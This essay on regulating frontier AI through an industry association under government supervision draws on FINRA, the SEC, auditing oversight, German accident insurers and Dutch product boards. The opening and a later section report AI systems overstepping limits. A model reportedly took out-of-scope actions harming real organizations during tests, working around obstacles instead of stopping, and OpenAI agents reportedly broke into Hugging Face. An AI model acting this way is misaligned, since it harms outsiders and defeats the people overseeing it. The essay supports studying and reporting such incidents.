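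Outside testers would also need to report incidents. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately allowed internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the association collected reports only from developers, it could miss incidents that happened during outside tests.

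A useful report would have to contain more than the harm done, since by that measure the Philadelphia tip was a piece of spam. Other labs would need to know:

- which model was involved, what it was asked to do and what its instructions permitted;
- how it reached the outside world, and which safeguards were switched off;
- whether it had evidence that the system was real;
- when the incident happened, how the developer found it and how widely it searched for others;
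- which outside suppliers or tools were involved;
- what the developer changed, and whether the change stopped the behaviour when tested.

Where possible, the report should also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, because nine incidents in 43 runs suggest a very different problem from nine in a million.

Anthropic attributes most of the website cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. If other labs reported the same pattern, the cause would probably be training methods they share; otherwise, Anthropic could look for a cause specific to Claude. A single developer cannot easily tell which explanation is right. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked all the cases it described, and other labs could try these tools on their own models.

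The association could separate urgent alerts from full analyses. A lab that found a faulty connection in a shared test would alert the others within a day, before it understood why the model had behaved as it did, and would send a full analysis some weeks later. The first alert would sometimes be wrong, and Anthropic warns that its view of the October cases may change. A lab that feared punishment for an early mistake would wait until it was certain, so the association could promise not to penalize a prompt report made in good faith, while still penalizing a lab that hid an incident or left the fault in place.

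Members would need technical details that nobody should publish, such as an unrepaired flaw in a government website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved for this reason and because they asked it to. The people affected have a stronger claim to be told than the other labs do, and should not have to wait for the analysis. Philadelphia's police could have deleted a false tip in July if someone had told them about it.

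## State supervision and the power to step in

An association that collects accident reports could also hide them, or be lenient with its largest members. Someone outside it has to be able to find out and act. The SEC has had that role in the self-regulation of American stockbrokers since the 1930s.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the stock exchanges mostly govern themselves, while the new SEC held powers in reserve. According to an article from the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. Their association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the SEC the next year.

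Joining NASD was voluntary, but members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other, which made staying out expensive. The SEC used its powers early. In 1945 it cancelled penalties that NASD had imposed on members for selling a utility's bonds below an agreed price.

Congress gave the SEC much more power in 1975. In the late 1960s trading had grown faster than brokers could process the paperwork, and dozens of firms failed or had to merge. The New York Stock Exchange had been slow to enforce its own rules on how much capital members must hold. Its members had also profited for generations from charging customers fixed commissions. The new law required SEC approval for nearly every SRO rule and let the SEC rewrite existing rules and punish SROs that failed to enforce them.

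In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. A FINRA rule now usually goes through four steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, often with advice from committees of member firms, and its board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments, typically for 21 days.
3. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer proceeding. With every extension, a decision can take 240 days.
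4. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with securities law, but it can later change the rule through its own rulemaking.

Penalties go through a separate process. A panel of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry decides whether a firm broke the rules. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC looks at the facts afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. An appeal to the SEC normally suspended a fine until the SEC decided, but an expulsion took effect at once, an exception that later caused FINRA serious legal trouble.

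A frontier lab can release more than one model in 240 days, so an AI statute would need shorter deadlines. The statute could also let the association update the details of a test without new approval, as long as the supervisor had approved the general method.

### Odd-eighths and Madoff

In the early 1990s NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and dealers earned the *spread*, the difference between the prices at which they bought and sold a share. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them almost never quoted odd eighths, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜. The spread on those stocks therefore rarely fell below a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost $250 to the dealers at that spread, compared with $125 at a spread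 of one eighth.

When newspapers reported the study in May 1994, dealers in several of the best-known stocks began quoting odd eighths almost overnight. After an investigation, the SEC reported in 1996 that NASD had failed to look properly into signs of the practice, and that dealers had too much influence over how it enforced its rules. NASD had been strict with a group of smaller firms whose trading cost the dealers money. The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. NASD also separated its regulatory staff from the business of running the market and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

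The SEC got real reforms only after two academics noticed a pattern in public prices. By then it had held its enlarged powers for almost twenty years and could have looked at the same prices. An AI supervisor should therefore publish as much test data as security allows, since outsiders may notice what it misses.

Bernie Madoff's fraud was a failure of the SEC at least as much as of the brokers' association. Madoff had chaired the Nasdaq market, and his brokerage was a longstanding member of NASD and then FINRA. In December 2008 he admitted that his investment business was a fraud. Customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. FINRA had examined the brokerage regularly, but the fraud was in the advisory business, where FINRA had no authority. The SEC did have authority there, and its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since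 1992. SEC staff examined and investigated Madoff several times without checking with an independent party whether he had made the trades.

An AI association that covered only released models would have a gap like FINRA's, which is a good reason for Thomas to include models that labs use internally. The SEC's mistake is harder to prevent by statute. A supervisor that suspected a lab of hiding a training run would need to ask the company that supplied the computing power, because the lab's own records might not show the run.

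### Auditing after Enron

The accounting profession had a weaker form of self-regulation than the brokers did, and lost most of it. From the late 1970s, the large audit firms inspected one another's work every three years under a program run by their professional association. No large firm ever received a failing report. The firms had a reason to be lenient, since an inspecting firm could itself be inspected the next year. In January 2002, about a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting scandal, Deloitte published a favourable review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

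Congress responded that July by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. The board's own staff inspect audit firms, the largest every year. The board is formally a private nonprofit corporation funded by fees, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and ruled that the SEC must be able to remove its members at will.

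In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. That July the SEC's chairman asked the head of the board to leave, and the commission later appointed a mostly new board. The board has survived, but with less political independence than its founders probably hoped for.

### Whether supervision drifts towards direct regulation

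The Cato article calls this pattern the "federalization" of self-regulation. An industry body starts with a good deal of freedom, but when it fails at something, Congress or the supervisor tightens the rules, and eventually the body needs permission for almost everything. In the article's extension of Douglas's image, the SEC has come out from behind the door and joined the brokers inside.

The history of the brokers mostly supports this, with one exception. For almost two decades the SEC itself regulated brokers who stayed out of NASD. In 1983 Congress ended that arrangement and required nearly all of them to join an SRO, which moved work from the government to the private body. FINRA still examines brokers and writes most of the detailed rules for them. Federal control over FINRA has grown greatly, but the SEC has not replaced it. Oversight of auditors did move to a public body, after a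 scheme in which nobody outside the profession had much power to correct a lenient review.

The drift toward tighter state control does not seem to be a failure, because the changes of 1975, 1996 and 2002 each followed a serious lapse by the private body. Streeck and Schmitter, whose theory depends on the state being able to regulate an industry itself, would expect a state to use that power occasionally. People would soon stop worrying about a supervisor that never did. A better criticism is that the corrections came only after investors had paid the wider spreads and Enron's shareholders had lost money they did not get back. Correction after the event is worth much less for an AI system that might help someone cause an epidemic.

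The drift also has a drawback, which the Cato article describes well. People choose self-regulation because it is quick and expert, and each new approval or appeal makes it slower. An AI association might end up as slow as an agency while the public still sees it as a club of the firms it regulates.

### The constitutional limit on private power

Courts, like scandals, push private governance toward state supervision. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, which dates from the 1930s, a private body may help to govern only if it works under a public agency that keeps the final decision. A year after *Schechter Poultry* ended the NRA's codes, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a revised coal law that let producers propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change.

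Horse racing has become the main modern test. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, responsibility for rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervised it but had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if the rule was unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the Authority's rules, modeled on the SEC's power over FINRA, and the court accepted that this solved the problem with rulemaking.

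The court did not accept the Authority's power to enforce the rules. Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. One veterinarian had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. The FTC can review a penalty, but Duncan thought this came too late because the private body had already enforced the rules by then. He compared the arrangement to letting car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police checking the fines afterwards.

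The Sixth Circuit disagrees. In December 2025 it upheld the law in an opinion by Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, reasoning that the FTC's control over the rules and its review of penalties together provide enough supervision. Oklahoma and its allies have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). Because appeals courts are divided on whether a federal law is valid, the Supreme Court has a strong reason to settle the matter eventually.

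In March 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, as Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports. Alpine sued, challenging FINRA's constitutionality, and FINRA then tried to expel it through a faster procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) calls the ruling narrow because the majority did not decide whether FINRA's wider powers are constitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

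FINRA changed its expulsion procedure. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's remaining claims, though Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she thought the claim about the right to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal.

The appeals court distinguished between expelling a firm and barring a person because, according to the passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*, a barred person can do other work during an appeal, while a firm that exists to trade securities cannot. If an association blocked the release of a startup's only model, the startup would be in much the same position as Alpine, so a court might require the supervisor to confirm such a block within, say, two weeks.

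Thomas's design already meets several of these objections. The supervisor must approve every rule and can enforce the rules directly against a lab. Thomas does not say whether the supervisor could halt an investigation the association had begun, which is the power Duncan found missing in horse racing. Adding that power would be a small change, but it would make the association slightly less independent, which some of its founders may not like.

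A voluntary body such as SAFA would avoid most of these problems because it would have no public power to misuse. It could publish tests and criticize a lab that failed them, as any private organization can.

### The Appointments Clause and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Another objection is to how the people who run such a body are appointed. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, usually with the Senate's consent, to appoint important federal officers. Congress can let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint lesser ones. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers, and that an AI version would be too. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't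 Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) makes a similar argument about private directors who hold government power.

Courts have so far mostly rejected this. Howell held that FINRA is a private entity, and the Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion about the horse-racing Authority, though it struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Under the Supreme Court's test, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it for public purposes and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If Congress wants to keep an AI association private, it therefore has an odd incentive to let the government supervise the directors' decisions closely but not choose the directors.

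The Supreme Court has also given the president more control over supervision by the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, it held six to three that the president can remove FTC members at will. For ninety years the law had allowed removal only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case on the same day.

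Thomas writes that because the decision lets the president control any agency, formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervisor to another. Independence would have to come from the association's own board, whose members the president could not remove.

This may be too hopeful. The Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". An AI association that fined labs under federal law would be doing something very similar. If the Constitution forbids Congress to shield a public commissioner from the president, it seems odd that Congress could get the same result by giving the job to a private board. Presumably the difference is that the supervisor, which answers to the president, can overrule the board, but then the board is only as independent as the president allows.

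Some protection would remain. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still impose procedures on agencies, such as requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. Thomas would limit the supervisor to subjects listed in the statute, require it to give reasons, and let courts review its changes to the association's rules. A president could still weaken a test for biological risk, but would have to do so publicly and defend the change to a judge.

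### Choosing a supervisor for frontier AI

A supervisor of the kind Thomas wants would have a lot to do. It would approve the association's rules and budget, hear appeals, inspect the association itself, decide which labs must belong, and write the rules for open-weight models. He finds fault with every existing candidate:

| Supervisor | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Unmatched experience of supervising SROs | No technical staff or security clearances for testing cyber or biological dangers |
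| An agency built from CAISI | Already has the core expertise | A Commerce Department home that traditionally promotes industry |
| A new independent agency | No old habits or loyalties | The hardest to get through Congress, and years to set up |
| A committee of several agencies | Covers more subjects | Cumbersome, judging by the committee that watches over financial stability |

He would build the supervisor around CAISI's model testing and its coordination with other agencies, and leave CAISI's work on technical standards where it is. The choice looks right on expertise. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add a reason to worry about the SEC, although they think a body reporting to it could be reasonable. Testing a frontier model for hacking ability could easily produce a finding that is itself a national security asset, which no examination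 of a stockbroker has ever done. A body with early access to every lab's models would also be a prime target for spies.

Nguyen and colleagues would set the rules for handling secrets before any arise. The public would see unclassified ratings, each lab would get its own confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see details of dangerous capabilities. They also want labs to promise access to their models, including unreleased ones, for as many years as the labs promise money. Otherwise a lab that disliked a result could refuse access next time.

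Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the advantages of an SRO, such as industry funding and salaries high enough to hire AI engineers (roughly $1 million a year, by his estimate). He doubts it would, and says it has never given a direct regulator these features. The auditing board is a partial counterexample, since public officials appoint its members but it is funded by fees and has paid well above government salaries. A similar board for AI would avoid most of the constitutional objections, though the president could control it more easily than a private association.

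The Cato article would divide supervision among agencies instead. A private body for cyber risks could answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, while CAISI would set a common minimum. Private bodies would write tests and audit labs, but an agency would either make any decision to punish a lab or block a model, or promptly review it before it took effect.

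This division makes sense for penalties, and courts would probably approve of it. It works less well for managing the dangers. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, the incident was both a cybersecurity problem and a loss-of-control problem. In such a case, two bodies might each expect the other to respond. A lab might also need several approvals for one model. The article admits that labs could choose the most lenient body.

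Others do not want the industry writing the rules under any supervisor. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Under Thomas's plan, the government would approve every standard but usually would not draft it. Whether this satisfies the request depends on how often the supervisor would reject weak drafts, and no statute can guarantee that it would reject them.

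### Requesting a rule and writing one

Thomas thinks an association left alone would write enough rules to satisfy its statute and then stop. To prevent this, Thomas would combine powers that two existing supervisors hold separately. FERC can order the electricity industry's standards body to propose a standard on a given subject, but it can't penalize an inadequate reply. The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules itself. Under this proposal, the supervisor could request a rule by a fixed deadline and write its own if the association's answer was late or inadequate.

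As an invented example, suppose the supervisor asks the association for a rule on AI systems that help build their successors. The association's own rule would cost the labs 10, and the supervisor's clumsier rule would cost them 15. If the labs stall, their expected cost is 15 times the chance that the supervisor imposes its rule, so stalling costs them less whenever that chance is below two thirds. If the supervisor's rule would cost 30, stalling costs them less only when the chance is below one third.

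A harsh fallback rule therefore makes the threat work even when the supervisor is unreliable, but the public is left with a bad rule whenever the threat fails. Making the supervisor more likely to act is better, and this requires staff who can tell an inadequate draft from a good one. However, the law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge, and that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Labs that expected to beat the supervisor in court would have less reason to write a good rule themselves.

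Another check would be to have any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, as Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, proposes in the Washington Examiner article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). This would force a review of whether the association had become a cartel. But a lab that disliked the rules could wait for them to expire, and Congress could let a working system lapse by failing to agree.

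### Public powers at the end of 2026

For now, the written law is mostly state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and requires independent audits from 2028.

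These laws mainly require companies to disclose information. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue that brings a developer under the law. But the laws could give a voluntary association more force than it would have alone. California can fine large developers that break their own published frameworks. If a lab wrote in its framework that it followed SAFA's standards, the state could fine it for ignoring them, although the lab could later rewrite the framework.

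Congress has produced many AI bills but has not passed any into law. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed a House committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

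The bills got tougher in the following weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, all of which would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place:

| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
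| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills would give rule-making power to an association of developers modeled on FINRA. The SAFE AI Act is the furthest from that model and the only one with a Republican backer, since Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

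In the meantime, the White House relies on pressure. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, though no statute backs it. The administration can stop a model when it wants to, as it did with Fable 5, but the lab then has no settled standard to meet and no ordinary route of appeal.

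## Seats for workers and the public

The people whom a dangerous model might harm have no formal part in the administration's dealings with the labs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027, a month after its deadline for hiring an outside auditor. The committee members are still company directors, who owe a legal duty to the company and its shareholders.

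Associative democracy would give those people a say. Cohen and Rogers would have the state pay to organize any who cannot organize themselves. A few industry associations have given seats to workers or members of the public, with mixed results.

### Germany's accident-insurance associations

Bismarck's law of 1884 required German industrial firms to belong to accident-insurance associations, the *Berufsgenossenschaften*, and membership is still compulsory. Injured workers received compensation whoever was at fault, and in exchange gave up the right to sue their employers in most cases. Employers paid the whole cost and ran the associations. Elected workers could comment on draft safety rules and sat on the panels that settled disputed claims, but they had no vote on how the associations were run.

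The Nazi government abolished this self-government, and when West Germany restored it in 1951, workers received half the seats. According to *Institutions of the German accident insurance system*, from the associations' umbrella body, DGUV, employers and insured workers now elect delegates to an assembly every six years. The assembly adopts the by-laws and elects a governing committee. Employers and workers have equal numbers in both bodies, so employers cannot pass a rule on their own.

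Few workers vote, because unions and employers' associations usually nominate exactly as many candidates as there are seats, and the law then treats the nominees as elected. A worker who dislikes the delegates therefore has little chance of removing them and cannot switch to another association. But the unions can train their delegates and pay for expert advice, which the community groups on South Africa's economic council could not do.

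A safety rule goes through four steps:

1. Specialists from employers, unions and public authorities draft it.
2. The association's assembly adopts it.
3. The federal labour ministry approves it, after consulting the states.
4. It then binds every member firm and every insured worker, and the association can fine violators up to €10,000.

Since 2008 the associations have been allowed to write such rules only where state law leaves a gap. Their inspectors can enter a workplace, demand documents and order changes, and can do so at once if the danger is immediate. State labour inspectors visit the same workplaces. Inspectors must involve the works council, so workers have a voice inside the plant as well as in the assembly.

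The associations set premiums after each year ends by dividing that year's actual costs among their members, as IHK's *Trade Association Accident Insurance* explains. A firm's share depends on its payroll and its trade's *hazard class*, which reflects how much accidents in that trade have cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an association must cover €12 million in costs. Its roofing firms pay €50 million in wages and have a hazard class of 8. Its office firms pay €500 million and have a class of 0.4. Multiplying wages by hazard class gives 400 million for the roofers and 200 million for the offices. The costs equal 2 percent of the combined 600 million, so the association charges each group 2 percent of its figure. The roofers pay €8 million, or 16 percent of their wages, and the offices pay €4 million, or 0.8 percent.

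This makes a dangerous trade pay for its own risks, but it does little to reward a careful firm. A roofing firm with 1 percent of the trade's payroll owes €80,000. If it spends €10,000 on guard rails and saves the association €40,000 in claims, its bill falls by only about €270. German law now addresses this by requiring surcharges or rebates based on each firm's own accidents.

The early associations had this problem. Guinnane and Streb's *Incentives that Saved Lives* (2012), which covers 1884 to 1914, finds that the system compensated victims well but at first failed to limit the growth of accident rates, partly because the law created faulty incentives and partly because nobody was willing to use the tools it did provide. The government regulator then pressed increasingly for rules that forced firms to adopt particular safety devices and practices. The published version, more cautiously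 titled *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (2015), argues that using the same rules and incentives more consistently would have done more good.

Thomas's levy on computing power would have a similar fault, because careful and careless labs would pay the same rate. The association would have to reward caution in some other way. The German bargain also compares well with the original version of California's SB 813. Both protected companies from lawsuits, but the German law guaranteed victims compensation in return.

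### The accident record

iwd, the information service of an employer-funded economic institute, reports that workplace accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in Germany fell by more than a third between 2002 and 2017. The table continues the series, using save.ch's *Germany* for 2019, DGUV Forum (2024) for 2020 to 2023, and DGUV for 2024. A reportable accident is one that kills someone or keeps them off work for more than three days.

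| Year | Reportable workplace accidents | Per 1,000 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 871,547 | 21.0 |
| 2020 | 760,492 | 18.4 |
| 2021 | 806,217 | 19.8 |
| 2022 | 787,412 | 18.3 |
| 2023 | 783,426 | 18.1 |
| 2024 | 754,660 | 17.3 |

The pandemic distorts the figures in the middle of the table because fewer people were at their workplaces. Even so, the rate in 2024 was about a sixth lower than in 2019.

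iwd mainly credits prevention and information campaigns. The obvious alternative is that Germans moved from factories to offices, but iwd also reports a long-term improvement in every branch of the commercial economy, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Better machinery, stricter state law and the transfer of some dangerous work abroad could still account for much of it. As with INPO, nobody can compare members with similar firms outside, because every firm had to belong.

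The effect of the workers' seats is even harder to isolate. Workers had already held half the seats for fifty years before the period iwd describes. In 2024 accidents fell by 4.4 percent in the commercial associations but rose by 3.8 percent among the public-sector insurers, according to DGUV's *Meldepflichtige Arbeitsunfälle*, although employers and workers jointly govern both. Still, employers have shared control of the system with workers for seven decades, and it covers more than 70 million people, including schoolchildren and students. This record counters the common objection that an association would become unworkable if the industry lost its majority.

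### The Dutch product boards

The Netherlands tried joint control on a wider range of subjects. A 1950 law allowed for *product boards*, public bodies that covered every firm handling a product, from the farm to the shop. Dairy, meat, fish and horticulture all had one. Recognized employers' organizations and trade unions appointed the members, so individual firms and workers did not vote for them. The same law created the Social and Economic Council, which supervised the boards. Employers' organizations fill a third of the council's seats, unions fill another third, and the government appoints independent experts to the rest.

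The boards could write binding by-laws on matters such as quality and animal health. They charged every firm in the trade a levy, which paid for research, inspections and advertising. They also administered some European farm policy.

The Dutch boards' most impressive late achievement was probably reducing the use of antibiotics on farms. Dutch farms had been among Europe's heaviest users, and resistant bacteria were spreading from livestock to people. From about 2011 the livestock boards made farmers register their antibiotic use, so that vets and farmers could compare farms. Sales of veterinary antibiotics fell by more than half between 2009 and 2014. But the government had set reduction targets and was ready to impose its own rules, so the boards acted under the kind of threat that Streeck and Schmitter considered essential.

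By then the boards were losing political support. Many businesses, especially small ones, resented paying for campaigns and studies they had not asked for. They could not leave, and they often did not belong to the organizations that filled the seats. In December 2011 the lower house of parliament called for the boards to be abolished, and the coalition that took office in 2012 agreed. The boards ceased to exist on January 1, 2015, and ministries took over their public tasks. Several farm sectors soon built new associations that could ask the government to make research levies compulsory again, which suggests that some of the boards' work was useful even to businesses that disliked them.

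The product boards had workers' seats throughout, but those seats did not make the firms that paid the levy any less resentful. An AI association could face the same resentment, since hardly any of the customers who would bear the cost of Thomas's levy would have a vote.

The unions did not give the wider public a voice either. Consumers had no seats, and dairy workers, like dairy owners, gain when people buy more milk. Employees of a frontier lab would have a similar interest in its sales, probably a stronger one if they own shares.

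### The Better Business Bureaus

American businesses have also tried to win public trust without giving the public seats. The Better Business Bureaus grew out of "vigilance committees" that advertising clubs set up from about 1912 to fight dishonest advertisements. Local firms paid for the bureaus, which sent shoppers to check claims, asked newspapers to refuse misleading advertisements, and passed serious cases to prosecutors. They also handled complaints and taught people to recognize swindles.

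The historian Edward Balleisen (2009) finds in *Private Cops on the Fraud Beat* that Better Business Bureaus did useful work but had clear limits. They were more willing to pursue marginal operators than established companies, which tended to be their supporters, and they relied on public officials to impose real punishment.

Some people continued to suspect the bureaus of favouritism. In 2010 a television investigation found that businesses in Los Angeles had improved their grades by paying to join, and that the local bureau had given an A-minus to a fictitious company named after Hamas. The national council changed its grading system and expelled the Los Angeles bureau in 2013. A century of public service had made the bureaus well known, but people still had reason to ask who was paying them. An AI association that certified its own members' models would face the same question.

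### FINRA's public governors

The public has a nominal majority on FINRA's board, where Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large ones. The board appoints the other three from particular parts of the industry.

The board also appoints the public governors, from names its nominating committee puts forward. Investors do not vote for them, and no consumer organization has the right to nominate one. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization. This restriction covers only about the previous year, so a brokerage executive can qualify fairly soon after retiring.

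There is little direct research on how these governors behave. In 2017 the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors against brokers, complained that several public governors had directorships or other ties in finance. The group has an interest in a tougher FINRA, but anyone can check whether a governor holds a directorship. Nguyen and colleagues report a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

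Studies of company boards give more reason for caution. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim, 2009) found that 87 percent of boards at large American companies were independent by the usual financial test. Only 62 percent still qualified when the test also counted social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared university or home region. The boards that passed the stricter test paid their chief executives less. This suggests that a rule about business relationships misses social ties that matter, though it does not prove that the friendships caused the higher pay.

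Social ties would be hard to avoid in frontier AI, where many of the leading safety researchers have worked together. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, whom SAFA's planners discussed as possible scientific advisers, both used to work at OpenAI. They may well be more critical of the labs than someone without such ties, but the public could learn very little about that from FINRA's definition of independence.

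### The boards proposed for AI

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wants a majority-independent board that includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and other recognized experts. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. Winning the award does not guarantee independence from the labs. Among past winners, Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023, Yann LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, and John Hennessy has chaired Google's parent company.

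Thomas thinks governors should be chosen for judgment, political skill and a readiness to challenge people rather than for eminence, because they would approve rules and decide disputes while the staff drafted the rules and ran the tests. He compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. He would have independent governors outnumber those from industry by two or three and serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

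A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate for each independent governor's seat. The candidate would then need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and, separately, a majority of the sitting independent governors. The government supervisor could then veto the choice.

On a board of 12, with seven independent governors and five from industry, a candidate would need four votes from the first group and three from the second, so three industry governors could block any candidate. That protects the labs from a hostile activist and makes it harder for a president to pack the board. But after a few rounds of replacements, the industry would have accepted every independent governor, and a consumer advocate who had spent years criticizing the labs would have little chance of getting a seat.

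Thomas recognizes that the first independent governors cannot be chosen this way, because there would be no sitting ones to vote. The statute would instead name them or create a selection committee that includes *civil society* (groups outside business and government). Giving civil society a lasting role in nominations would be a small change and preserve some of that initial balance.

SAFA's planners have mainly discussed who would run it. Besides the former officials and researchers already mentioned, 李 lists David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. None of the reported candidates comes from a union, a consumer group or an organization of people at risk. The list covers only the chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The companies could still add people from these groups to a board, but there is no report that they plan to.

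| Body | Who holds the seats | Who chooses the non-industry members |
|---|---|---|
| Berufsgenossenschaften | Employers and insured workers, equally | Workers, in practice mostly through unions |
| Dutch product boards | Employers' organizations and unions | Recognized unions |
| FINRA | 12 public and 10 industry governors | The board itself |
| Hassabis's plan | A majority of independent experts, with industry, government and open-source seats | Not settled |
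| Thomas's July plan | Independent governors, with a minority from industry | Both groups of governors, subject to the supervisor's veto |
| SAFA | Not settled | Not settled |

### Experts or representatives

The case for experts is strong but limited. A governor who cannot tell a demanding biological test from an easy one has to rely on the judgment of the staff or a lab. The early German associations improved when a knowledgeable regulator insisted on particular safety devices. Representatives may also feel obliged to win something for their own supporters, as some of the newer groups did in Ireland.

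But experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a disaster, and that two more months of testing would halve that chance. Experts can estimate both figures. Whether the reduction is worth the delay depends on how much people value the model's benefits, and on who receives those benefits and who bears the danger. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Mackenzie Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. That position is reasonable to argue for, but Altman has no mandate to decide the matter for everyone else.

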